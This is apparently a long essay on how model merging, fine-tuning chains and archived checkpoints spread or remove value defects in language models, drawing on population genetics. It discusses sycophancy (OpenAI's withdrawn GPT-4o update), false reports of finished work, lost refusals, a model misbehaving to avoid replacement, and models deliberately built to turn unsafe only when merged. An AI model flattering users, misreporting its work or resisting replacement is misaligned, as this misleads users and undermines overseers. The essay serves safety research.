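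Safety data of this kind can't restore what all the parents have lost, because the refusals came from the parent models and the researchers discarded any harmful question that no parent refused. They also measured only responses to unsafe prompts, so a merged model that passed could still flatter or deceive its users.

### When merging makes an expert safer

Other researchers have used merging to repair unsafe expert models. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) combined models specialized in medicine and finance with the chat version of Llama 3. The share of safe answers rose from 67.8% to 99.7% for the medical model and from 79.7% to 99.7% for the financial one. Their scores in their own fields fell by less than half a point.

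The arithmetic of the merge helps to explain why this worked better. Let A be the changes that turned the pretrained model into a safe chat model, and D the changes that turned it into an expert. Thakkar and colleagues added both in full:

merged weights = pretrained weights + A + D

Hammoud and colleagues started from the chat model and moved some fraction λ of the way towards the expert. Leaving aside the trimming that TIES does, this gives

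merged weights = pretrained weights + (1 − λ)A + λD

Here every increase in the expert's share removes some of the alignment training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Thakkar and colleagues tried a blend that also diluted A, the medical model still gave 95.5% safe answers. Their experts were safer to begin with than OpenBioLLM, and they used a different classifier to judge the answers.

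The method failed on a Qwen 2.5 mathematics expert, which lost both safety and mathematical skill. A programming expert from the same family became safer and lost little skill.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, merged fine-tuned models with the aligned models they came from. Training Llama 3 on doctor-patient conversations had raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 0% to 30.06%. Merging the fine-tuned model with its parent lowered the rate to 0.32% and slightly improved its medical score.

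Farn and colleagues chose the mixing ratio on task skill alone, so the safety gain was a case of hitchhiking. The mixture with the best medical score also contained enough of the aligned parent to restore most refusals. Safety did not improve on a second test, where Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to use software tools gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time before the merge and 9.4% after it.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that merging only selected layers with a safe model also restores safety while preserving skill. In all of these repairs, the researchers deliberately included a parent they knew was safe. A developer who picks partners by leaderboard rank may have no safe parent in the merge.

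### Which parents and which base model

Later experiments confirm that ordinary merging often reduces safety. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged the chat version of Llama 3 with a mathematics expert, a programming expert or both, using four existing methods. The chat model complied with 21.5% of harmful requests. Eleven of the 12 merged models complied with more, but none complied with more than its least safe parent.

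With Mistral, the chat model complied with 54.75% of harmful requests, the mathematics expert with 46%, and the three merges that could be scored with 55.75% to 63.75%. In both this study and that of Hammoud and colleagues, merges less safe than all of their parents occurred with Mistral but not with Llama 3.

*When Skills Meet Safety*, by Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), points to weak safety training in the base model as the reason merging can make a model less safe. The researchers merged three chat models with a harmless mathematics adapter and with an uncensored model, using four methods at five mixing strengths, for 120 merged models in all. Before merging, Llama 3.1 complied with 17% of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 with 20% and Mistral with 48%. The mathematics adapter did not raise the rates for Llama and Qwen, but the uncensored model raised them to as much as 54% and 61%. Mistral's rate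 rose to between 51% and 65% with either partner.

The merging method hardly mattered, as the four methods' results agreed to within 3.5 percentage points. A developer who wants to avoid importing a defect should therefore look first at the parents and the base model. The researchers traced most of the mathematics merges' slight apparent safety advantage over the original models to errors in scoring requests for copyrighted text.

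In some cases, merging can't make a model worse than both its parents. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed two chat models with their own pretrained versions in shares from 10% to 90%. Scores on a toxicity test fell as the pretrained share grew, then levelled off near the pretrained model's score. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the pretrained model. The Mistral results show that this limit does not hold for merges between different fine-tuned models.

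### Six generations of merging

These experiments each merged models only once, but Gilestro followed a population through six generations of training and merging. Three lineages started from the same model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and stored what they learned in LoRA adapters. In each generation, every lineage was trained on 300 examples of one new skill and 150 examples reviewing its earlier skills. The six skills included answering science questions, finding answers in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to.

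The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so in the first two generations a lineage's partner had only skills that the lineage lacked. By the sixth generation, the lineage had all of its partner's skills. Each merge averaged two adapters at whichever of three ratios scored best on held-out questions. Gilestro ran each merging rule with three random seeds.

| Rule for merging | Final accuracy over six skills |
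|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge until generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation, reviewing with self-generated examples | 0.31 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |

Lineages that merged every generation matched those that never merged for three generations, then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Choosing the best of three merge ratios did not prevent this, because sometimes all three were worse than not merging. The collapse disappeared once a lineage could keep its parent unchanged. These lineages led early on, at 0.68 compared with 0.60, but the lineages that never merged caught up, so merging gave no lasting benefit. A single model taught all six skills reached 0.80.

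In every seed, merging with an ancestor worked better than merging with another lineage. The ancestor lacked the lineage's three latest skills but had not learned any skill in a conflicting way. Lineages that merged with an ancestor still finished well below those that never merged, presumably because merging kept diluting their newest skills. An ancestor would also lack any defect the lineage had acquired since, so the same merge might dilute recent defects, though Gilestro did not test this.

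He wrongly predicted that lineages would refuse merges when the partner had little to offer. The refusal rate rose from 44% to 100% as partners became less useful, but their usefulness changed along with the generation number, so either could have explained the rise. He therefore ran a second schedule, in which partners had nothing new to offer at first, most in the third generation and nothing again at the end. The refusal rate still rose steadily, from 44% to 89%. Over both schedules, it rose with the generation number and showed no detectable link with what the partner could offer.

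Two further schedules moved a pair of skills with conflicting answer conventions to the start or the end, but the collapse did not move with them. Its timing may depend on how long the adapters have been trained or how many skills they hold, but these increase together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Gilestro also tried selection between lineages, replacing the lowest-scoring one with a copy of the highest-scoring one after each generation. Lineages that never merged reached 0.804, and those with the option to merge reached 0.793, so merging gave no advantage even with selection.

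None of these runs measured a value trait. The rule that prevented the collapse compares only accuracy, so it doesn't protect traits that don't affect accuracy. It would accept a merge that answered a few more science questions correctly but refused half as many harmful requests as its parent. A developer could extend the rule to value defects by also requiring each child to match its parent on a safety test.

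### Scoring models on agreement

A safety test needs a standard, and for many values nobody has a list of correct answers. Developers may then ask other models to judge, which risks replacing correctness with agreement. Gilestro explored the extreme case in a simulation of 60 agents, each with 12 genes, over 80 generations. The population came close to the best possible solution when he scored agents on how well their genes worked, used recombination, and preserved diversity. When he scored them only on agreement with one another, they converged on a wrong answer.

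Gilestro acknowledges that this failure is built in, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. Such a rule would remove a value defect only if a minority of agents had it. If 6 of the 60 agents have the defect, each of them agrees with 5 others and each sound agent agrees with 53, so selection removes the defective agents. If 40 have it, each defective agent agrees with 39 others and each sound agent with only 19, so selection removes the sound agents.

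Scoring on agreement therefore penalises rare defects and rewards common ones. If all but one of the models in a pool learned flattery from the same popular teacher, the one that corrected its users would score poorly. Only a standard from outside the pool, such as human-checked answers, could reverse this.

### How merged models grow alike

Repeated merging can also turn a rare defect into a common one, because it makes models more alike. Hu and colleagues measured this similarity as model kinship, the correlation between two models' weight changes from their common ancestor. Starting from three fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, they repeatedly merged the best-scoring models. The top score reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped rising. By the fourth generation, the models being merged had kinship of 0.94 to 0.98.

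Hu and colleagues then added merges between the best model and its most distant relative, and the top score rose by 0.41 points to 69.13 by the fifth generation. That gain is too small to prove much, but the stall also appeared in public models. The researchers traced two lines of descent behind a highly ranked merged model and found that both improved rapidly and then plateaued.

A defect is fixed once every model in a pool has it, and no merge within the pool can then remove it. Hu and colleagues measured similarity in weights, not in values, so they don't show how quickly a real defect would become fixed.

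Their scores do show that including a value-related test in an average may not protect the value. One of their three benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The merge with the highest average, 68.72, scored 50.9 on TruthfulQA and 75.1 on mathematics. Another merge averaged 68.11 and scored 61.0 on TruthfulQA and 63.8 on mathematics. A developer who chose the first merge for its higher average would have lost about ten points on TruthfulQA and gained about eleven on mathematics. Requiring a minimum TruthfulQA score would prevent this.

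A pool that has lost a good behaviour can only regain it from outside, through further training or by merging with a more distantly related model. Hu and colleagues found that merges with distant relatives can bring larger gains but carry more risk. A distant relative may also bring defects new to the pool, so the merged models need safety tests that cover more than the pool's known faults.

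## How interactions among defects decide whether recombination removes them

Recombination helps selection by producing some children with unusually few defects and others with unusually many. How much this lowers the mutation load depends partly on epistasis, the way the harm from one defect depends on which others are present.

### Calculating epistasis

Let w₀ be the fitness of an individual with neither of two defects, w_A and w_B the fitness with one of them, and w_AB the fitness with both. Then

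epistasis = w_AB × w₀ − w_A × w_B

Epistasis is zero if each defect multiplies fitness by the same factor whether or not the other is present. With w₀ = 1 and w_A = w_B = 0.9, two independent defects would leave a fitness of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the fitness with both is actually 0.70, epistasis is −0.11 and the defects are synergistic, meaning they do more harm together than expected. If the fitness with both is 0.85, epistasis is +0.04 and the defects are antagonistic.

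Value defects could compound each other's harm or overlap. A medical model that flatters patients and invents references might do more harm than the two faults would do separately, added together, because an invented study makes a patient's wrong guess more convincing. But if two fine-tunes each stop a model from refusing the same requests, the second has few refusals left to remove.

Synergy matters more as defects build up. In an example from the University of Houston's *Sex* (2006), the first mutation lowers fitness by 5%, the second by 10% and the third by 15%. That leaves a fitness of about 0.73, compared with 0.86 if each had lowered it by 5%.

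### Why synergy gives recombination an advantage

Take 1,000 individuals, of which 250 have no defect, 250 have only A, 250 have only B and 250 have both. If the fitness with both is 0.70, two rounds of selection with recombination in between work like this:

1. In the first round, 250, 225, 225 and 175 individuals survive. Synergy has killed extra double mutants, so too many of the survivors have exactly one defect.
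2. Recombination shuffles the defects. If the shuffling is complete, the number of individuals with one defect falls from 450 to 434. The number with none rises from 250 to 258, and the number with both from 175 to 183.
3. The second round of selection has more of these extreme individuals to act on. Each double mutant that dies removes two defects from the population.

When defects are antagonistic, more double mutants survive selection than expected. Double mutants and defect-free individuals are then both more common than they would be if defects were combined at random, and recombination converts some of them into individuals with one defect. This reduces the variation in fitness that selection acts on, so recombination slows the removal of defects.

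| | Fitness with both 0.70 | Fitness with both 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect-free individuals before and after shuffling | 250 and 258 | 250 and 247 |
| Share with defect A after round two, no shuffling | 41.80% | 45.85% |
| Share with defect A after round two, with shuffling | 41.64% | 45.87% |
| Survivors of round two, no shuffling | 777.5 | 835.6 |
| Survivors of round two, with shuffling | 776.7 | 835.5 |

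The effect is tiny for two defects and one round of shuffling. Even in the synergistic case, shuffling leaves about one fewer survivor in the short term. It turns pairs of individuals with one defect each (average fitness 0.9) into pairs of one clean individual and one double mutant (average fitness 0.85).

### Kondrashov's argument

Kondrashov (1982), in *Selection against harmful mutations in large sexual and asexual populations*, calculated how large the benefit becomes when many mutations are involved. His populations were infinite, so Muller's ratchet could not operate in them. In an asexual population, the load at balance is

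load = 1 − e^(−U)

where U, as in Haigh's model, is the average number of new harmful mutations per generation. The load is 63% when U is 1. Epistasis makes no difference to it, because the best class can hold steady only if its advantage in offspring makes up for the share lost to new mutations, and that share depends on U alone.

In a sexual population, epistasis does affect the load. Kondrashov compared three rules under which 20 mutations are fatal. Under the linear rule, each mutation lowers fitness by 0.05. Under the threshold rule, individuals with up to 19 mutations have full fitness. The intermediate rule falls between these two. All three are synergistic, even the linear one, because each fixed loss takes a larger share of the remaining fitness. The table gives average fitness when U is 2.

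| Rule | Asexual population | Sexual population | Advantage of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2.1 times |
| Intermediate | 0.14 | 0.41 | 3.0 times |
| Threshold | 0.14 | 0.66 | 4.9 times |

Sex helps because each death removes more mutations. Every generation adds two mutations per individual, and selection has to remove the same number to keep the balance. Under the threshold rule, all the asexual survivors carry 19 mutations, so any child with a new one dies. The children that die carry only about 2.3 more mutations than the survivors, so 86% of them have to die. In the sexual population, survivors carry about 16 mutations on average and those that die carry about 22, so only 34% have to die.

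Kondrashov returned to the argument in 1988, and geneticists call it the mutational deterministic hypothesis. Asexual females can produce twice as many daughters as sexual females. According to the University of Houston account, the hypothesis explains how sex overcomes this disadvantage only if individuals gain an average of at least one new harmful mutation each and the mutations are synergistic.

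Under another of Kondrashov's rules, which resembles selection by leaderboard, individuals with more mutations than average die and all the others are equally fit. Mutations then accumulate without limit in an asexual population, because the cutoff rises with the average, but their number levels off in a sexual population.

### Objections to the argument

Mutation may be too rare in many species. In *Deleterious Mutations and the Evolution of Sex*, Keightley and Eyre-Walker (2000) estimated U from protein-coding genes in a range of animals. U increased with generation time, and they predicted that it would be far below 1 in species with short generations.

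The evidence for synergy is also mixed. *Deleterious Mutations, Variable Epistatic Interactions, and the Evolution of Recombination* (Otto and Feldman, 1997) reviews experiments that let mutations accumulate in fruit flies. In one, the flies' viability fell steadily over 40 generations with no significant epistasis. Another, over 60 generations, showed synergy. A curve fitted to its results gives a fitness of 0.975 with one mutation and 0.655 with five. If the mutations acted independently, fitness with five would be 0.88. An experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* showed no epistasis.

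Such experiments could miss synergy that favours sex. *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination* (Peck, Waxman and Welch, 2012) shows that such synergy can be almost impossible to detect with current methods.

Synergy can also be too strong for increased recombination to evolve. Otto and Feldman studied when a gene that increases recombination between two other genes would spread. Such a gene benefits in the long run if it stays with the defect-free descendants it helps to create. If it lies far from the other two genes in the genome, it soon separates from those descendants and is mostly left with the short-term loss of fitness from shuffling. When fitness with a single defect is 0.9, an unlinked gene spreads only if fitness with both defects is between 0.78 and 0.81. The synergistic example, at 0.70, is below that range. A gene that separates from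 the nearer of the two in 10% of offspring can spread when fitness with both defects is between 0.65 and 0.81.

Recombination is favoured under even fewer conditions when epistasis varies among pairs of mutations. Using estimates based on the fly data, Otto and Feldman calculated that free recombination would be favourable if U exceeded 0.29 and every pair were equally synergistic. The minimum U rose to 0.44 when the variance of epistasis equalled its average strength on their standardised scale, and to 0.91 when the variance was twice that strength. When the variance was three times that strength, no mutation rate was high enough. They consider large variation likely because mutations that affect the same biochemical pathway probably interact more strongly than mutations in unrelated pathways.

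These limits apply to a gene that has to spread by natural selection. AI developers decide how often to merge, and they can discard bad children before anyone uses them. They can therefore accept children that are worse on average if the best one is better.

### How recombination helps without epistasis

A rival explanation depends on chance. Suppose one lineage in a finite population has defect A and another has defect B, and both have a fitness of 0.9. Selection favors neither, so both defects persist. A lineage with neither defect would soon take over, while one with both would soon disappear. The lineages that last together therefore tend to have different defects, and recombination between them can produce a child with neither, even if epistasis is zero.

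This obstruction, which geneticists call Hill–Robertson interference, makes selection on one gene less efficient when its neighbours are also under selection. Muller's ratchet and hitchhiking are both forms of it. In 2006, Peter Keightley and Sarah Otto reported simulations in which interference among harmful mutations was enough to favour recombination. The benefit grew with population size, even though the ratchet slows in larger populations.

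*An Evolving Genetic Architecture Interacts with Hill–Robertson Interference to Determine the Benefit* (Whitlock, Peck and colleagues, 2016) measured the interference in simulated populations by estimating effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random drift. With 100 individuals, the effective size was 72 in sexual populations and 46 in asexual ones. With 10,000 individuals, it was 5,957 and 510. Interference therefore reduced effective size by a larger proportion in the larger asexual populations.

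This explanation suits model lineages better than Kondrashov's does. A developer usually has a few candidate parents, each with its own history of fine-tuning, rather than an enormous population at mutation-selection balance. If each parent has defects that the other lacks, recombination can help whether those defects are synergistic, independent or antagonistic. The developer still needs a merging method that can separate the defects and a test that can identify the children without them.

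### How recombination can create synergy

Epistasis can evolve. In 2006, Ricardo Azevedo, Christina Burch and colleagues published simulations of artificial organisms, each a small network of genes that switched one another on or off. According to the University of Houston, sexual reproduction led to synergistic epistasis in many of the simulated worlds, so sex helped create the conditions that favour it. Sexual populations also became more resistant to mutations.

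Recombination puts genes into new combinations, which can break gene networks that worked well in the parents. Whitlock and colleagues explain that selection therefore favours networks that tolerate recombination, and these also tolerate mutations better. In their simulations of 10,000 individuals, sexual populations ended up 4% fitter than asexual ones. This advantage is small compared with the twofold cost of sex in many species, and in the short term, even a 1% cost cancelled the advantage of switching to sex.

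The result also depended on how densely the genes were connected. Sex had an advantage when 5% of the possible links between genes existed, but not when 2% did. A network of 75 yeast genes was estimated to have 2.4% of its possible links, though Whitlock and colleagues warn against comparing their random networks too closely with real ones.

Regular merging might likewise favour models whose behaviour survives merging, which could make both their skills and their defects harder to dilute. This is speculation based on simulated genes, and the effect would require many generations of merging, with selection among the merged models.

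### Why epistasis alone can't predict an average

When one parent has defect A and the other has defect B, recombination can produce four kinds of child: one with neither defect, one with only A, one with only B and one with both. The formula for epistasis compares the fitnesses of these four. A plain average of the parents produces a fifth kind, with both defects at half strength, and we cannot tell how harmful that is from the fitnesses of the other four.

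If two defects move the model along the same internal direction, the effect of combining them is linked to the effect of diluting them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes that harm grows with the square of the distance the model moves. Suppose this is true, and that either defect alone does 5% harm, which leaves a fitness of 0.95. The effect of having both then depends on the directions of the two movements.

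| Movements | Fitness with both at full strength | Epistasis | Fitness of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| At right angles | 0.90 | about 0 | 0.975 |
| Opposite directions | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.00 |

Two equal movements in the same direction together do four times the harm of one, so the defects are synergistic, but averaging them recovers nothing. In this simple case, the synergy that gives recombination its advantage in Kondrashov's theory is a sign that averaging won't help.

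A behavioural threshold can also make defects synergistic. For example, a model might refuse a request when an internal danger signal is at least 5. The signal for a certain request is normally 10, and each defect lowers it by 3. With one defect the signal is 7 and the model still refuses, but with two it is 4 and the model answers.

Suppose that two parents have two such defects each, all four different. Both parents answer the request. Their average has all four defects at half strength, which lowers the signal by 6, so it answers as well. If a child instead inherits each defect whole or not at all, 5 of the 16 combinations have at most one defect, and those children refuse. A developer who made ten children at random would have a 98% chance of getting at least one that refuses. However, four of those five combinations still contain one defect, and this test can't distinguish them from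 the one with none. The remaining defect could pass to the next generation and cause the failure again in a model that also has another defect.

Testing parent models separately can't rule out harmful interactions. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that were safe on their own but unsafe once merged.

A developer's selection rule can also create synergy between defects that don't affect each other's behaviour. In a family of models, fitness is the chance of becoming a parent. If a developer adds up a model's faults over many tests and rejects any model with more than three, the first three faults don't lower its fitness, but the fourth reduces it to zero. This is Kondrashov's threshold rule, under which sexual populations did best. It would help recombination remove only the faults that the tests count.

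### What existing experiments suggest

Gilestro lists harm from merging entangled skills in language models as an untested hypothesis. He has reproduced the harm only in his simulation of inheritance. Some safety experiments still allow a rough calculation of how defects interact.

When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned medical adapter with a harmless one in equal parts, its broad misalignment almost vanished, but it hardly fell in an equal merge with a misaligned financial adapter. If the financial adapter is also nearly harmless at half strength, then two changes that do almost nothing separately do nearly full harm together. That would be very strong synergy, which could arise if both adapters shift the model in the same direction and misalignment rises steeply along it. Alternatively, the harmless adapter may have actively suppressed the misalignment. Testing each misaligned adapter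 at half strength without a partner would help to distinguish these explanations.

The same two adapters might be antagonistic at full strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives misaligned answers to 1% of questions with half of either change, 40% with one whole change and 50% with both whole changes. Two halves in the same direction add up to one whole change, so their epistasis is 0.60 − 0.99², or about −0.38. For two whole changes it is 0.50 − 0.60², or +0.14, because the first has already done most of the possible damage. So a single epistasis value may not describe a pair of defects at every strength.

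The chains of fine-tunes by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide another check, because they tested Llama 3 after each task alone and after each pair of tasks. Treating the share of harmful requests refused as fitness, and setting the original model's share to 1, gives these results:

| First task, then second | Expected if independent | Observed | Epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, summaries | 0.56 | 0.74 | +0.18 |
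| Summaries, programming | 0.56 | 0.74 | +0.18 |
| Programming, science | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Science, programming | 0.70 | 0.83 | +0.12 |
| Summaries, science | 0.72 | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| Science, summaries | 0.72 | 0.83 | +0.11 |

Four of the six values are clearly positive, so the second fine-tune usually did less damage than expected. The two negative values are small and could be due to chance, since each result comes from one run and 240 requests. Antagonism would make sense if different tasks weaken the same refusals, but the second task may also have repaired some of the damage from the first.

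The order of the tasks also matters, whereas an organism with mutations A and B has the same genome whichever mutation came first. Adding separately trained task vectors avoids this problem because the sum is the same in either order.

In Guo and colleagues' longer chain, each of the first three fine-tunes removed a larger share of the remaining safety score than the one before. That looks more synergistic, but all the chains followed the same order of subjects, so law and programming may simply do more damage than medicine.

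### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test could use four value defects, such as lost refusals, flattery, invented references and false reports of finished work. Researchers would train one adapter for each defect and one for every combination of two, three or four defects, using the combined data for the combinations and the same base model throughout. Training each of these 15 adapters with five random seeds would take 75 runs. The repeats are necessary because results varied widely between seeds in several of the experiments on inherited traits.

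The researchers would then test every model for all four defects and calculate epistasis for each of the six pairs. Detecting small interactions requires long tests. In the antagonistic example, with fitnesses of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, each model would have to answer about 700 questions before the estimate of +0.04 was twice its standard error. The six pairs would also give a first idea of how much epistasis varies, which Otto and Feldman found to be important.

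Next, the researchers would add the four single-defect adapters to the base model, each at zero, half or full strength. None of the 81 combinations requires more training. Combining adapters at full strength would show whether adding separate changes has the same effect as training on the defects together. It may not, since merging failed to reproduce a jointly trained ability in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments. Using adapters at half strength would show how each defect responds to dilution, both alone and with other defects.

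The last stage would compare averaging with screened recombination. Two parents would each have two of the defects. For recombination, the researchers would make ten children, choosing at random whether to include each adapter in each child, and keep the child that scores best on a screening test. For averaging, they would try ten mixing ratios and choose among them with the same test, so that both methods had the same number of attempts. They would then use a separate set of questions to measure the defects in both winners. They would run the comparison twice, once screening for values and once screening for skill alone, to show how much of any benefit depends on testing for the defects.

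If the defects share a direction, the averages should be about as harmful as their parents, and the best recombinants should be much safer. If halving each defect makes it disappear and the remnants don't combine to cause harm, a plain average should do as well as the best recombinant, without any search.

Separate adapters make recombination unusually easy, because each defect has its own adapter, which a developer can leave out. In ordinary fine-tuning, several defects and a useful skill may depend on the same weights. A harder version of the experiment would train both of a parent's defects and one skill into a single adapter, then build the children by taking each layer whole from one parent or the other.

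## Archived checkpoints, reversion and retraining from scratch

Recombination has to rebuild a sound model from damaged ones. A developer who saved a copy before the damage can simply load it again.

An archived checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that persists without offspring, which removes a condition Muller's ratchet depends on. As long as someone keeps the file, chance can't eliminate the least-loaded class, the models with the fewest defects. The models in use can still accumulate defects, but reverting to the checkpoint can reverse their decline.

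Archived checkpoints can undo a defect only if one of them was saved before the defect appeared. If Trunk, the ancestor in the invented family, already flattered its users, no checkpoint made after it would help.

### Seed banks and frozen bacteria

Gilestro compares merging a model with its ancestor to a seed bank. Many plants leave seeds in the soil that sprout years later and bring older versions of genes back into the population. But buried seeds eventually die, and which ones sprout is a matter of chance, so a natural seed bank delays losses but may not prevent them.

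Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* is a closer parallel. Lenski founded 12 populations from one ancestor in 1988, and his laboratory froze samples of each every 500 generations. The frozen cells stop dividing but stay alive, so researchers can revive them and compare them with later generations.

The samples also help to date a change. One population began to feed on citrate after more than 30,000 generations. The researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples of different ages, and the later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again. Earlier mutations had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve.

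A developer can date a defect in a similar way. Suppose the oldest of 20 checkpoints is sound and the newest is defective. Testing the middle one shows which half of the history contains the change, and about five tests will find the first defective checkpoint. This works only if the defect stays visible once it appears. The last checkpoint to pass may also be partly damaged, so going back a little further is safer. Wang and colleagues found that a model's weights can change a lot before its safety score falls much.

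Reverting to an earlier checkpoint discards whatever the lineage has learned since. Returning from Medic-2 to Medic-1 removes the flattery and the warmer writing, but leaves the weakened refusals. Returning to Trunk restores the refusals but also loses the medical training.

### How long a defect can go unnoticed

Suppose a developer keeps the last W models in a lineage and audits each new one before it replaces the oldest copy. If each audit finds a certain defect with probability d, the chance of finding it while a clean copy remains is

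1 − (1 − d)^W

Each audit misses the defect with probability 1 − d, and after W misses in a row the last clean copy is gone. With d = 0.1 and W = 20, the chance of 20 straight misses is about 12%, so the developer has about an 88% chance of finding the defect in time.

| Chance of detection per audit (d) | 5 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
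| 0.1 | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 33% | 87% |

Storage rarely prevents developers from keeping old checkpoints. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer can also thin out the older checkpoints. Eight copies that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 generations old cover a long history. But to escape a defect that arose 70 generations ago, the developer would have to go back to the oldest copy and lose another 58 generations of sound training.

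A larger archive doesn't make detection faster. When d is 0.1, it takes ten audits on average to find a defect, so even a developer who keeps every checkpoint loses about ten generations of training by reverting.

The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the defect, which may not be true when the same test is repeated. Suppose a test can never detect half of all defects and finds each of the others with probability 0.2 per audit. The average d is still 0.1, but the chance of finding a defect within 20 audits is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 49%, and adding more checkpoints cannot raise it above 50%. In the extreme case, a test always finds one defect in ten and never finds the other nine, so 20 audits find nothing that the first audit missed.

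Adding a different test helps more than adding checkpoints. If two tests each miss half of all defects, and their misses are independent, only a quarter of defects escape both. The maximum share that can be caught then rises from 50% to 75%.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

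None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, so d was close to zero for this defect. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short delay exposed many people to the flawed update.

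The cause seems to have been an interaction among several changes that OpenAI had combined, each of which looked beneficial alone. One was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded sycophancy directly.

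Reverting was fairly easy because OpenAI noticed the defect after one update and still had the previous version. It did mean giving up the better memory and fresher data that the update was meant to provide. The restored version was more balanced but may still have been somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception block a launch, which should raise d for later models.

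Developers don't always return to an earlier checkpoint when they find a fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests, training and monitoring. The company repaired the model this way and kept its new abilities.

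### Who keeps old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

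In explaining its promise to archive released models, Anthropic mentions users who value particular models, research on older models, the models' possible welfare, and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement. These reasons have little to do with repairing lineages, but the archive would also allow the company to return to an earlier release. The promise does not cover checkpoints saved between releases, so a developer relying on such an archive might have to discard a whole release's worth of training to remove one defect.

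Storing a model's weights costs much less than running the model for the public. Anthropic calls preservation a low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published in early 2026, Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for its other models.

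Models in public repositories are less protected because their owners can delete them. If Trunk's owner deleted it, Medic-1 would still work because its file contains a complete set of weights, but Coder's adapter would be useless to anyone without a copy of Trunk. If no copies of Trunk remained, the medical lineage would have lost its last ancestor with intact refusals, which would be a click of the ratchet.

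Developers could sometimes rebuild Trunk from its descendants. If somebody had published Coder both as an adapter and as a complete model, subtracting the adapter's changes from the complete weights would recover Trunk, apart from rounding errors. Averaging Trunk's surviving children would give an approximation. If 16 children had moved equally far from Trunk in unrelated directions, their average would be a quarter as far from Trunk as each child. However, any change all the children shared, such as weaker refusals, would remain in full.

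Deletion also does little to contain a defective model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own computers, so it could replace the model for everyone within a day. But if the owner of Medic-2 withdrew it from a public repository, downloaded copies would keep working, and so would Pupil and Blend, which other people made from it.

### Averaging with an ancestor

A developer can also partly revert a fine-tuned model by averaging its weights with those of the model it started from. This helps only if averaging weakens the defects from fine-tuning before it weakens the skills gained from it.

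They usually did in tests by Farn and colleagues. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 330 harmful requests, averaged over three training runs. The original chat model answered 1.2% of these requests.

| Training task | Harmful requests answered, fine-tuned | Harmful requests answered, merged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
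| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Using software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The merged models lost no measurable skill. The medical model kept about 8% of the harm that fine-tuning had added, and the tool-using model kept 55%.

The choice of merging method also mattered. On the medical task, DARE and a method that follows a curved path between the two sets of weights scored 0.58, compared with 0.57 for the plain average. But models merged with these methods answered 23% to 24% of the harmful requests, about six times as many as the plain average. A developer who chose the method with the best medical score would have kept most of the defect. Farn and colleagues also warn that a merged model may inherit biases or unsafe behaviour from the ancestor.

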